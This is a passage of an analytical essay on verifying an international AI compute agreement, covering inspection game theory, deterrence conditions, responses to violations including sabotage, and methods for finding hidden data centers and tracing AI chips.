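Even a small monthly risk of exposure becomes large if a project takes years. Let *h* be the chance of exposure in any one month. If it stays the same throughout, and each month is independent of the others, the chance of exposure within *m* months is

1 − (1 − *h*)ᵐ.

If inspectors have a 5% chance of detecting a project each month, it stays hidden for 24 months with probability 0.95²⁴, or about 29%. Inspectors would expose about 71% of projects within two years. If projects needed five years, inspectors would expose about 95% of them.

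Now suppose there are ten independent two-year projects. The chance that inspectors expose all ten is 0.71 to the tenth power, or about 3%, so the chance that at least one stays hidden is about 97%.

| Monthly chance of exposure | One project exposed within two years | At least one of 2 stays hidden | At least one of 10 stays hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 21% | 95% | almost 100% |
| 5% | 71% | 50% | 97% |
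| 10% | 92% | 15% | 56% |
| 20% | 99.5% | 1% | 5% |

The skeptics and their opponents can both be right, because they are answering different questions. A government deciding whether to cheat cares about its own project, and a 71% chance of exposure might deter it. Inspectors have to worry about every project. To have a 95% chance of exposing all ten within two years, they would need a monthly chance of about 20% of exposing each one.

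However, a project that stays hidden may still fail. Suppose one in ten projects that stay hidden for two years builds something dangerous. A single project then has about a 3% chance of doing so, and the chance that at least one of ten does is about 26%. The ten would also have to share the available chips. If 500,000 H100-equivalents escaped monitoring, ten equal projects would have 50,000 each, and each would be much slower than a single project with all 500,000.

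These monthly chances are made up, like the success rates in the previous section. The real chance would change over time, and would probably be higher while a project was buying chips and building than after it had begun routine operation.

### When several detection methods fail together

A violator is much more likely to be exposed if it has to evade several independent forms of monitoring. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025), proposes six "largely independent" layers of verification, each of which could in principle verify compliance on its own. Three are technical: security features inside chips, devices that read the traffic between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three are whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and national intelligence.

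The technical layers need much more research before states could trust them against a determined cheat. The traffic readers and sensors must also sit next to the chips they monitor, so they can't reveal a data center that nobody has found. The search for hidden sites would rely heavily on whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence, and Baker and colleagues describe the effectiveness of all three as unclear. Whistleblowing depends on the number and loyalty of the accomplices, and interviews depend on how well they lie. A small, loyal staff would make both less useful and leave foreign spies with fewer people to recruit.

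Suppose, for illustration, that suppliers, utilities, employees and foreign intelligence each have a 30% chance of exposing a project. If these chances are independent, the project has a 76% chance of being exposed by at least one of them. Now suppose that half of all projects have a good secrecy program, which reduces each chance to 5%, while the other half are careless and face a 55% chance from each watcher. The average for each watcher is still 30%, but the overall chance of exposure falls to 57%. The careful projects face only a 19% chance, and they make up about 95% of the projects that stay hidden. The governments best able to run a good secrecy program are also likely to have the most chips and researchers.

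Inspectors can also use what one method finds to guide another. Satellite analysts can learn where to look from an employee's tip, and a spy can get the name of a company to investigate from unusual customs records. Wasil and colleagues likewise expect the strengths of some methods to make up for the weaknesses of others.

A cheating government can order its own utilities, banks and customs officers to keep quiet, but it cannot command a foreign satellite operator or alter a foreign chip company's sales records. That makes foreign suppliers especially valuable sources of evidence against a state. They will be less useful against China if it comes to rely on its own chip industry, which MIRI says already produces some notable AI chips.

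## How much detection is enough, and how soon

An agreement can survive without exposing every covert project. It may be enough for governments to think cheating isn't worth the risk, or for other countries to find the dangerous projects in time to stop them. Whether this would be enough for AI depends on what a violator stands to gain and lose, how long the violation takes, and how other countries would respond if they found out.

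### When cheating does not pay

Suppose a government gains *G* from a violation that stays hidden and loses *L* if others detect it, while compliance brings neither gain nor loss. If the detection probability is *p*, cheating is worth (1 − *p*)*G* − *pL* on average. This is negative, so cheating does not pay, when

*p* > *G*/(*G* + *L*).

With a gain of 10 and a loss of 90, the detection probability only has to exceed 10%. Inspectors could miss almost nine violations in ten and still deter a government that reasoned this way. If the gain is ten times the loss, the threshold rises to 10/11, or about 91%.

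| Gain compared with loss | Detection probability needed |
|---|---|
| One ninth | 10% |
| Equal | 50% |
| 10 times | 91% |
| 100 times | 99% |
| 1,000 times | 99.9% |

In the earlier example, the 71% chance of exposure within two years would deter a government if its gain were less than about 2.4 times its loss.

If the prize is decisive, the skeptics' argument for near-perfect enforcement applies again. The gain, *G*, is enormous, while sanctions and even air strikes can take away only so much. And since nobody could punish the winner afterwards, only detection before someone wins counts toward *p*.

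A project that stays hidden can still fail. If the prize is worth ten times the loss from being caught, but only one hidden project in ten succeeds, the expected gain from staying hidden equals that loss, and the chance of detection needed for deterrence falls from 91% to 50%. Keeping chips and experts away from covert projects therefore helps deter them even when it doesn't expose them, because it makes them less likely to succeed.

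The gains and losses in the formula are political judgments, and they differ from country to country. Avenhaus and Krieger (2020) describe a dispute about this in *Inspection Games over Time*. It took place at the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. For a single state, inspectors can choose a detection probability that reflects its incentives. Administrators wanted to do the same for several states with different incentives, and the American statistician Carl Bennett remarked that they were "looking for a technical solution of a political problem". An AI agreement would have the same difficulty, because a detection probability that deterred a country with few chips and little hope of winning might not deter the United States or China.

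Deterrence also depends on what the violator believes. A government that underestimates foreign intelligence services may cheat even if its real chance of exposure is 95%. Those services usually keep their best methods secret, which helps them catch violators but does little to discourage anyone from trying.

### The inspection game

The condition above treats the detection probability as fixed. In practice, inspectors decide how often to look, and a violator tries to guess what they will decide. Game theorists call this an inspection game. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) traces the subject to work on arms control in the 1960s and surveys later uses, including auditing and environmental surveillance.

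In the simplest version, inspectors choose whether to visit a site while the state chooses whether to violate the rules there. A visit costs the inspectors *c* and exposes any violation in time to prevent harm. A missed violation causes them damage *D*, which is larger than *c*.

| | State complies | State violates |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors visit | Inspectors lose *c*; state gets 0 | Inspectors lose *c*; state loses *L* |
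| Inspectors stay away | Both get 0 | Inspectors lose *D*; state gains *G* |

The only equilibrium is a mixed one, in which each side chooses at random, with probabilities that leave the other nothing to gain by switching. If inspectors always came, the state would comply and the visits would waste money, but if they never came, the state would cheat.

Inspectors visit with probability *G*/(*G* + *L*), because at that rate the state does equally well by cheating and complying. The state cheats with some probability *q*. A visit costs the inspectors *c*, and staying away costs them *qD* on average. These are equal when

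*q* = *c*/*D*.

Suppose a state gains 10 if it cheats undetected and loses 90 if it is caught, while a visit costs inspectors 1 and undetected cheating does 50 in damage. Inspectors then visit 10% of the time, and the state cheats 2% of the time. If the penalty rises from 90 to 190, inspectors visit only 5% of the time, but the state still cheats 2% of the time. Undetected cheating rises slightly, from 1.8% to 1.9% of occasions.

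Around 1990 the political scientist George Tsebelis concluded that heavier penalties do not reduce violations in games of this kind, but only let the inspectors inspect less often. The violation rate falls if inspections get cheaper or if a missed violation would do the inspectors more harm. If a missed AI project could mean extinction, *D* is far larger than any inspection budget, and there would be hardly any cheating in the game.

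Heavier penalties still deter violations if inspectors keep to their schedule. Tsebelis's result depends on inspectors cutting back when penalties rise. Avenhaus and Krieger instead treat the number of inspections as fixed, because the IAEA works with a budget that its member states have agreed on.

Inspectors can also do better by announcing how likely a visit is, but not when it will come. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) builds on a 1966 analysis by the mathematician Michael Maschler, in which inspectors publicly commit to a random schedule. They might set it with a roulette wheel that the state can check. In the example, if the announced rate is just above 10%, the state's best choice is always to comply. The inspectors then pay for a visit about one time in ten, so their average cost is about 0.1, compared with 1 in the mixed equilibrium. The commitment has to be credible,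 because once the state complies, the inspectors are tempted to save money by skipping visits.

Limiting the number of visits creates another problem, which Melvin Dresher studied in 1962. In his game, inspectors spread a few visits over a larger number of periods, and the state can count the visits as they happen. Suppose there is one visit for four periods, with the same gain of 10 and loss of 90. By von Stengel's formula, the inspectors should visit in the first period with probability 1/13. Even if they plan the remaining periods as well as possible, the state can expect to gain about 2.3, because after the only visit it can violate without being caught. If the inspectors commit to their schedule as Maschler suggested, the state complies until they have used up their visits and then violates.

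The MIRI draft, by Scher and colleagues, has a limit of this sort. It would allow at most 20 challenge inspections a year in any one country unless the executive council changed the number. A state that had received all 20 by September would have little to fear from further inspections until the new year. This gap matters more for a project that could finish in a few months than for one that needs several years, and satellites and informants could still detect either in the meantime.

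### Detection in time

*Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) says inspectors should deter violations and, where that fails, detect them with the highest possible probability and as soon as possible. Early detection matters because other countries need time to respond.

Paul Nitze, who had negotiated with the Soviet Union over intermediate-range missiles, gave the best-known version of this standard to the US Senate in 1988. He called verification effective if the United States could detect any militarily significant violation in time to respond and deny the other side the benefit of the violation. Under this standard, inspectors could miss small violations. They would not need to find every cluster of 20 chips, provided that nobody could do anything important with so few.

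The IAEA defines a significant quantity as the approximate amount of nuclear material that might be enough to make a bomb. This is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or an amount of highly enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235. The agency also estimates the conversion time, which is how long a state would need to turn the material into the metal parts of a weapon.

The agency's traditional timeliness goals are based roughly on the conversion times. It aims to detect the loss of a significant quantity within one month for fresh plutonium or highly enriched uranium, three months for spent reactor fuel, and a year for natural or low-enriched uranium. Inspectors have planned their sampling to give a 20% to 90% chance of detection, depending on the material and the facility.

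Inspections of stored spent fuel show how such goals work in practice. Avenhaus and Krieger describe sites with 80 to 190 sealed casks. Each cask holds 19 fuel elements, and each element contains about one significant quantity of plutonium, so even one broken seal matters. Inspectors take a full inventory once a year and can visit up to three times between inventories. Avenhaus and Krieger assume in their model that the inventory will reveal any theft.

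Suppose inspectors have 100 casks to monitor and want to detect a theft an average of six months after it happens, even if the thief picks the best moment. They could visit once and check 84 seals, twice and check 50 each time, or three times and check 46 each time. The single visit needs the fewest checks overall, but at five minutes per seal it takes seven hours.

Avenhaus and Krieger also calculate how detection time affects deterrence. In their model, a violator gains *d* for every quarter that a violation goes unnoticed and incurs a penalty *b* when inspectors find it. Cheating is a net loss on average if the expected time to detection, in quarters, is less than *b*/*d*. With only the yearly inventory, a violation that begins in January runs for four quarters, so the penalty has to exceed a full year of gains.

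If the inspectors make one surprise visit, after the first quarter with probability 1/3, the second with probability 1/2 or the third with probability 1/6, the violator can expect at most 11/6 quarters, or five and a half months, before being caught. A penalty less than half as large is then enough, provided the inspectors never miss a violation when they visit.

This calculation suits a violator who profits steadily, such as a factory that saves money every month by polluting a river. A covert attempt at superintelligence might deliver its entire benefit at the end, and the average time to detection would then be a poor guide to its chance of success. A monitoring system that finds half of all projects in their first month and the rest after two years has an average detection time of about a year, yet half of all 18-month projects would finish undetected. A system that always took 15 months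 would have a worse average but would catch every 18-month project before it finished.

An AI agreement would need its own equivalents of the significant quantity and the conversion time. On the figures used earlier, a hidden cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents reaches 10²⁷ FLOP in four months, so inspectors would have to find it within a month or two to leave time for a response. The IAEA can keep its numbers for decades because the physics of plutonium does not change, but an AI agreement would have to revise its numbers more often because training keeps getting more efficient. If the computing needed for a given capability kept falling threefold each year, a system that takes four months to train now would take the same cluster about 40 days next year and about two weeks the year after.

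### After detection

In his 1961 *Foreign Affairs* essay *After Detection—What?*, Fred Iklé, then an analyst at the RAND Corporation, argued that a government thinking of cheating on an agreement worries more about the consequences of discovery than about discovery itself. He also argued that democracies might well find reasons to let a violation pass. The evidence may be open to dispute. Responding costs money, may lead to war, and requires the leader who signed the agreement to admit that it failed.

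The deterrence condition can take this into account. Let *r* be the chance that other countries respond effectively to a violation they have detected, and suppose the violator keeps its gain if they do not. Cheating then fails to pay only if

*p* × *r* > *G*/(*G* + *L*).

If other countries act on only half of the violations they detect, the 10% threshold in the first example becomes 20%. At that rate, if a violator would gain as much from success as it would lose from being punished, even perfect detection would only make cheating break even. Better satellites would not help a coalition that was unwilling to act on the violations it detected.

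Leaving the agreement is a weak response on its own. If the United States caught China cheating and merely resumed its own training runs, China would lose the benefits of cooperation but keep its head start.

Scher and colleagues try to settle in advance how members would respond to a suspected violation. Under their draft, a member that suspects another must first notify it. The accused state has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself, half the time that the Chemical Weapons Convention allows. If the explanation is unsatisfactory, the executive council can order a challenge inspection, and the accused state must open the site within 24 hours. In the meantime, other members may watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it. The accused state has a say in who the inspectors are. A week could easily pass before anyone entered the building, not counting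 the council's deliberations.

If the council finds a violation, it can order more monitoring, make the state give up AI hardware, or call for sanctions. The draft also permits what it calls protective actions, which include sabotage by cyberattack, the seizure of chips and military strikes on data centers. Members may use these only as a last resort against attempts to build superintelligence, and would normally have to try sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council first. A member that attacks must state publicly what it is targeting and when it will stop.

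A single member can apparently take protective action on credible evidence, and the council reviews the action afterwards. This partly makes up for the veto that the United States and China would hold over inspections, since neither could forbid the other to act. But the other members promise not to treat a measured strike as a provocation, and a nuclear power seems very unlikely to keep that promise after missiles have hit its data centers.

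The drafters spell all this out because they consider the threat of force central to the agreement, and they point to past strikes and sanctions against nuclear programs. The threat is believable against a small state, but the United States and China have more reason to doubt it, because either would risk war by attacking the other. *r* is therefore probably lowest for these two countries, which pose the greatest danger because they are the most able to run a large covert project.

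### Deterrence by sabotage

Some strategists think the threat of attack could provide most of the necessary restraint without a treaty. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) dismiss a voluntary moratorium as implausible because armed forces want the capabilities it would forbid and each side would suspect the other of working in secret. They expect states to sabotage any rival project that seems close to giving one state dominance over the rest or escaping its makers' control. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, by analogy with the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and argue that it already exists.

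One proposed ladder of increasingly aggressive steps begins with espionage and moves on to covert interference with training, open cyberattacks on data centers or their power plants, and physical attacks. At the top are broader hostilities, including threats against targets that have nothing to do with AI. Each step is available if the one before it fails, although its proponents think physical attacks would probably be unnecessary.

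Successful sabotage reduces the gain from cheating, *G* in the deterrence condition, whereas a sanction adds a penalty. This makes sabotage attractive when the prize is too large for any penalty to match. A government that is confident its rivals will ruin a project before it finishes has little reason to fund one.

Hendrycks and colleagues consider sabotage relatively easy. The largest data centers are above ground, and no current defense could protect them there from hypersonic missiles. Burying one would make construction take three to five times as long and raise the total cost to hundreds of billions of dollars. Rivals could still recruit insiders or interfere during construction. Nobody has tested whether a government would carry out such sabotage.

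To keep the standoff from turning into a war, *Superintelligence Strategy* proposes that states agree on what each step of the escalation ladder means, build data centers far from cities, and open their facilities enough for rivals to tell a dangerous project from an ordinary AI service. The threat of sabotage would give each side the leverage to demand this access. These proposals resemble an arms control agreement more than the paper's criticism of a moratorium might suggest, and the paper describes the standoff as unlikely to last for decades.

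Arnold (2025) objects in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* that governments could not tell when to act. Chips and data centers are visible, but they may be a poor measure of how close a rival is to superintelligence, because progress also comes from better algorithms and more efficient use of data. Senior American officials said they were surprised in January 2025 when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model, having used far less infrastructure than its American competitors. Arnold adds that work may be spread over many laboratories and that a breakthrough could come faster than spies can report it. Arnold also warns that spying can itself increase tensions, especially since a spy who monitors a rival's work can also steal it.

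In a standoff without agreed rules, a state would have to judge how close its rival was to a technology that nobody has built, and then decide whether to start a conflict over it. An agreed limit on computing would make that judgment easier, because inspectors would only have to establish whether someone had exceeded the limit or hidden a cluster, which requires no theory of how superintelligence will arise. The limit would not help against a breakthrough that needed very little computing, and neither would the threat of sabotage if nobody knew where the work was happening.

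A covert project is harder to sabotage because saboteurs need an address, or at least the name of someone who works there. Hendrycks and colleagues say that satellite images can easily reveal undeclared data centers, but Koopmanschap and Barten found that this is mainly true of large sites whose owners do not try to hide them.

### Breakout time and response time

Other countries have to detect a violation, confirm it, decide what to do and then do it, all before the violator finishes. Let *B* be the breakout time in months and *R* the time they need for everything after detection. They must then detect the project within its first *B* − *R* months. If the chance of detection is *h* in each month, as in the earlier example, the chance of stopping the project in time is

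1 − (1 − *h*)ᴮ⁻ᴿ.

The table uses the same invented monthly chance of 5% and assumes that a response, once it comes, always works.

| Breakout time | Immediate response | Response takes 1 month | 3 months | 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 19% | 14% | 5% | 0% |
| 12 months | 46% | 43% | 37% | 26% |
| 24 months | 71% | 69% | 66% | 60% |
| 36 months | 84% | 83% | 82% | 79% |

A project with 10,000 H100-equivalents would take roughly three years to reach 10²⁷ FLOP, so slow diplomacy would do little harm. With 100,000, the same run takes four months, and a coalition that spends three of them arguing has almost no chance of stopping it. Even an immediate response would fail four times out of five at this rate of detection, so a short breakout time calls for better detection as well as faster decisions.

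A large hidden cluster would exceed the MIRI draft's ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP before any procedure could respond. Ten thousand chips would cross it in 28 hours, before the accused state had to acknowledge a complaint. The agreement could survive this only while a model trained just past the ceiling was still far from dangerous, and nobody can say how long that would last if the project kept going.

Governments could also gain time by getting rid of hardware. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the world decommissioned its AI chips and the factories that make them, a state that broke the agreement might need a decade or more to rebuild. Almost any response would then be fast enough. They decided against this because they want people to be able to keep using existing AI, even though that means a shorter breakout time. They remain optimistic that good verification and political will could make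 up for the shorter time.

Breakout time could shrink in a way that chip counts don't capture. If an AI system began to improve itself very quickly, as Arnold fears, the dangerous stage might last only days or hours. A coalition would then have to stop projects well before that stage, on less certain evidence that they were heading toward it.

### The cost of a false alarm

Arnold gives an example of a false alarm in which American spies see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it is racing for superintelligence, when it is actually preparing a nationwide cloud service. If the United States responded with sabotage, China might retaliate, and the mistake could lead to a conflict between the two countries.

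False alarms can outnumber correct ones even if the monitoring is good. Suppose inspectors look at 200 unusual sites, two of which hide a covert project. Their method flags 90% of the sites that hide a project and only 5% of those that don't. They can expect about 10 false alarms and fewer than two correct ones, so a flagged site has only about a 15% chance of hiding a project.

A second method that was equally accurate and fully independent would raise this to about 77% for sites that both methods flagged. But it would wrongly clear one in ten of the guilty sites that the first method caught, and it would use up some of the time left to respond. The two methods might also not be independent, because a secret but legal military computing center could look suspicious to a satellite analyst and a spy for the same reasons.

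How sure a government should be before it attacks depends on which mistake it fears more. Suppose that attacking an innocent site costs *F*, that failing to stop a real project costs *D*, and that an attack on a real project succeeds and has no other cost. If the chance of guilt is *P*, an attack is worth its risks when

*P* > *F*/(*F* + *D*).

If attacking an innocent site and missing a covert project are equally bad, the government should wait until guilt is more likely than not. If missing a project is nine times worse, a 10% chance of guilt is enough, and the government in the example should attack after the first warning, when the site is still probably innocent. The leaders most afraid of superintelligence would therefore enforce an agreement most reliably, but they would also make the most false accusations and launch missile strikes over some of them. Leaders who were more afraid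 of war would wait for the second or third check, and might wait too long.

This dilemma gets worse if each side knows that the other faces it. A government that expects its rival to strike on weak evidence may decide to strike first. Arnold warns of this spiral in a standoff based on sabotage, and it could also happen under a treaty that authorized attacks.

Innocent states have good reason to want accurate inspections, and *Inspector Leadership* (2009), a chapter on the theory of verification, notes that both sides benefit from avoiding false alarms. An innocent state under suspicion can clear its name by opening the site. That is a good argument for the 24-hour deadline in the MIRI draft, since a quick visit does far less harm than a mistaken attack. The argument works poorly for military sites, where even an innocent government may refuse to let foreigners in.

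False alarms also weaken deterrence, because they make compliance less rewarding. Suppose that an innocent state has a chance *a* of suffering the penalty *L* by mistake. Cheating then fails to pay only if

*p* > (*G* + *aL*)/(*G* + *L*).

With a gain of 10 and a loss of 90, a 5% chance of wrongful punishment raises the detection probability needed to deter cheating from 10% to 14.5%. If innocent states were as likely to be punished as guilty ones, no penalty could deter anyone, however severe.

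## Finding hidden data centers

No inspector has ever searched for a data center hidden to break an AI agreement. Koopmanschap and Barten give the best public estimate of what inspectors could find. They judge that sites below about 10,000 H100-equivalents are much harder to find, even if the owners don't try to hide them. They could not rule out that an owner who did try could hide a site of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think the larger one would be difficult to conceal.

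### What satellites can see

Analysts look at the equipment around a building because satellites cannot photograph chips through its roof. The nonprofit research group Epoch AI maps AI data centers from satellite images, permits and news reports. According to the map's *Methodology*, the combination of cooling equipment, backup generators and an electrical substation distinguishes a modern AI data center from a warehouse or factory.

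Cooling equipment is especially useful because it also indicates how much power a site uses. At a Google data center in Omaha, Epoch counted seven cooling towers with two large fans each and estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, almost exactly what a permit stated. But at a Microsoft data center in Wisconsin, Epoch mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, which is unrealistic for a building of that size.

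Smaller sites need less cooling, and their cooling equipment looks more ordinary. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents fits into a building of about 2,000 square meters but needs large chillers or a row of cooling towers. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that only 3% of American commercial buildings under about 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones, so a row of towers looks odd on such a small building. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use the same air-cooled chillers as a hospital or supermarket. One with 100 fits into a 12-meter container and needs only the kind of packaged air conditioning found on 43% of American commercial buildings.

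Even some very large sites lack the usual signs. Amazon's standard data center has no obvious cooling fans outside, yet it can hold tens of thousands of the company's Trainium chips. Epoch expects this design to become less practical as chips produce more heat in less space.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* concentrates on sites of at least 50 to 100 megawatts, because smaller ones may occupy existing buildings or city centers and have no clear signature. That minimum is five to ten times the limit Koopmanschap and Barten suggest. The report found satellite images valuable for checking companies' claims about construction progress, which were not always accurate. It also cites Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who argued in 2024 that images show little about the number and type of chips inside.

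In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2025) doubt that satellite images can distinguish AI data centers from other data centers. They suggest adding infrared images, since a building full of constantly running chips may stay at nearly the same temperature all day. Aircraft and drones can take more detailed pictures than satellites, but a government can bar them from its airspace.

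### The evidence for the 10-megawatt limit

The estimate that satellites can detect data centers down to about 10 megawatts depends heavily on one test. Joshua Clymer built a classifier to recognize data centers in satellite images. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it found every site in his sample above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that size, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts.

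Four sites are too few to show that small data centers cannot be detected. A classifier that detects half of them would still miss all four about 6% of the time. The sample also had no sites between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so the classifier might have detected sites much smaller than 10 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that a single analysis cannot establish the smallest detectable site. They do not say how often the classifier mistook other buildings for data centers, which would matter a lot in a search of an entire country.

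The limit also applies to electricity rather than computing power, and the relationship between the two is changing. Koopmanschap and Barten allow about one kilowatt per H100-equivalent. Epoch puts OpenAI's Stargate data center in Abilene, Texas, at 824 megawatts and 1,019,000 H100-equivalents. At that ratio, 10 megawatts would support about 12,000 H100-equivalents. As chips become more efficient, a site with the same computing power will use less electricity, need less cooling and be harder to find.

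### Power records

Most commercial buildings use much more electricity at some hours than at others, while a data center draws nearly the same amount around the clock. Utilities could therefore look for large, steady loads. However, cryptocurrency mines, smelters, paper mills and chip factories have them too. American officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency mining sites, some as large as 500 megawatts.

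The number of candidates rises quickly as inspectors look for smaller sites. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate by Pilz and Heim of 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide above 10 megawatts, a range that is probably too low, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. The second range leaves out the many shops, cold stores and telephone exchanges that use as much power as a small data center.

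Suppose a screening method wrongly flags 5% of innocent data centers, and a fifth of the world's data centers are in one country. At the upper end of each range, inspectors would have about 13 false alarms there if they looked only at sites above 10 megawatts, but 300 if they included sites down to 0.1 megawatts. With the MIRI draft's 20 challenge inspections a year, they could visit all 13 sites within a year, but would need 15 years to visit 300.

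Power records are most useful alongside satellite images, because a building that looks ordinary from above may still use a suspicious amount of electricity. But inspectors can get the records only if the utility cooperates, and Koopmanschap and Barten think a determined owner could defeat this method for a data center of any size.

### Documents, people and other signals

Epoch's searches often begin with a tip. It learned from *The New York Times* that Amazon was building data centers in Mississippi, then searched satellite images of Madison County until it found cleared land and buildings that matched an Amazon site in Indiana. While looking for a Meta data center in Ohio, it also came across new Amazon and Microsoft sites.

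Treaty inspectors could ask for more than Epoch can. Baker and colleagues suggest using records from companies that supply specialized data center equipment other than chips, since a secret site would need that too. They also propose checking that declared data centers match their declared designs, as inspectors already do at nuclear facilities. This could reveal a hidden room with extra chips.

All of these sources become less informative as sites get smaller. A small data center buys less equipment, attracts less attention from the press and employs fewer people who could become whistleblowers.

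Intercepting communications would probably add little, because nearly all the data that chips exchange during training stays inside the site. Agencies can also measure vibrations, noise or electromagnetic emissions, which is particularly helpful with underground sites. But the sensors have to be close by, so this works better for confirming a suspicion than for searching a country.

### Estimates by size

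Koopmanschap and Barten's conclusions for each size are as follows.

| H100-equivalents | Power | If the owner does not hide it | If the owner tries to hide it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Satellites detect it reliably | Difficult to hide, but not impossible |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Mostly detectable, mainly by satellite | Cannot be ruled out |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Hard to tell from ordinary buildings | Harder still |
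| 100 | 0.1 MW | No distinctive sign from outside | Little left to hide |

These are judgments, not measured detection probabilities, and they don't estimate how quickly inspectors would find a site. The column on concealment is especially uncertain because there is little research on it.

In *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) found that only a state willing to accept high costs and long delays could feasibly train on 100,000 H100-equivalents underwater, because large training runs need constant hands-on repairs. They think underground or disguised sites on land are more likely, and expect an underwater site to be easiest to notice while it is being built or maintained.

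Finding every site of 10,000 H100-equivalents or more would make a ceiling of 10²⁷ FLOP much easier to enforce, since a smaller site would need more than three years to reach it. It would help little with enforcing the MIRI draft's ceiling, which a site of 100 H100-equivalents could exceed within months without looking unusual from the outside.

### Known owners and known locations

Inspectors could also start with the chips and trace where they went. Using Epoch's data, Koopmanschap and Barten report that 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips, or 78%, can be traced to the company that owns them. They estimate that only 15% of the chips are in data centers that Epoch had located.

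The total appears to measure computing power, not physical chips. Epoch's *Largest AI Data Center* gives 20.2 million H100-equivalents for the end of March 2026, and Epoch's map covered 5.2 million of them, or 26%. The 15% figure dates from November 2025, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, so Koopmanschap and Barten seem to have combined an older percentage with a newer total.

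Tracing chips to their owners is inexact. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* estimates total sales mostly from chip makers' revenue, then divides them among buyers using company statements, analysts' estimates and press reports. For example, Epoch AI's *Methodology* for these estimates assigns Microsoft about 21% of Nvidia's data center revenue in 2025. Epoch does not track individual chips from the factory to a building.

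It is easier to estimate who owns AI chips than where they are, partly because a few companies buy most of them. By Epoch's count, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. An inspector who knew this would still have to find out which buildings the chips were in, and some might be in other countries. Epoch groups many smaller buyers under "Other" and assigns chips sold to Chinese companies to China as a whole. It does not track smuggled chips, so it may list them under the wrong owner.

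Locating a data center still leaves uncertainty about what it contains, since Epoch often has to infer the number and type of chips from the site's power. But it at least gives inspectors a place to visit.

Epoch's map has improved quickly. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* page put its coverage at 44% of global AI computing power in September 2026, across 86 sites. By December 3, the estimate was 46%, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. Much of the computing power missing from the map a year earlier was evidently missing because Epoch hadn't found it yet or companies hadn't finished building it, not because it was hidden.

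The map is still a poor test of how well anyone could find small secret sites, because it gives priority to the largest data centers and covers mostly the United States. At the end of November it included 99 sites with a combined capacity of 15.7 gigawatts, an average of about 160 megawatts each. Epoch warns that the many sites under 100 megawatts could together hold a significant amount of computing power.

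Researchers using public information can also study large sites in China. In November 2026, Epoch estimated that Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, had 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest data center. Horinger's share is roughly 100,000 H100-equivalents, the largest size in the table above. But analyzing a known data center is much easier than finding a secret one.

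### How many chips could be missing

Production records can limit the amount of hidden computing even if inspectors have no idea where it is. Let *P* be the total ever produced, *D* the amount inspectors have verified in declared sites, and *W* the amount they know to have worn out or been destroyed. The hidden capacity is then

*P* − *D* − *W*.

If factories had produced 20.2 million H100-equivalents, and inspectors had verified 19 million and confirmed that 200,000 had been scrapped, the inspectors would know that one million were missing even if the building that held them was hidden.

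This method could miss many chips even if the estimate of total production were only slightly wrong. If the estimate were 5% too low, inspectors could overlook about a million H100-equivalents, and even a 0.5% error would amount to about 100,000. Inspectors with access to factory records could be far more accurate than Epoch, which has to work from revenue and estimated prices. However, they would have less reason to trust those records if the government they suspected owned the factories.

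Koopmanschap and Barten use public data to make a rough estimate of how large a hidden cluster could be. Epoch could not trace about 4.5 million of the 20.2 million H100-equivalents to a particular company. It attributed 1.12 million of these to China, and the other 3.36 million belonged to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace much of the 4.5 million, leaving about a million unaccounted for. They treat this as an approximate upper bound on the largest hidden cluster.

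The estimate is not a strict bound, because the paper does not calculate how much of the 4.5 million further work would trace. The paper also counts a chip as accounted for once its owner is known. That makes sense if a private group is hiding chips, but a government might be able to use chips that belong to a well-known company.

The MIRI researcher's guess that 10,000 to 500,000 H100-equivalents would escape monitoring is lower than Koopmanschap and Barten's estimate, which covers all the computing that is unaccounted for in public data today. The guess covers only what would remain hidden after governments had signed an agreement, declared their chips and let inspectors look for the rest, assuming this effort went well. It amounts to 0.05% to 2.5% of 20.2 million H100-equivalents. The AI Futures Project's estimate that inspectors would miss 1.5% of existing chips would come to about 300,000,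 which is within this range.

Neither figure is low enough to rule out a dangerous project, but a single site with a million H100-equivalents would be very easy to spot. According to Epoch, only Colossus 2 and the Stargate site in Abilene are that large. The missing chips would more likely be spread across many smaller sites, and the danger would depend on whether someone could gather them in one place or train one model across several sites.

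The stock of chips will also grow. Epoch estimates that Nvidia shipped almost three times as much computing power in 2025 as in 2024. If inspectors overlooked the same percentage of a much larger stock, they would miss many more chips.

### Searching for sites or tracking chips

Tracking chips has a big advantage over searching for hidden data centers, because a chip is equally easy to count at the factory whether it will go to a site with 100 others or 100,000. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that the search for hidden capacity will determine whether verification succeeds, but they do not recommend concentrating research on it. Progress may be easier in tracking new chips and monitoring declared ones.

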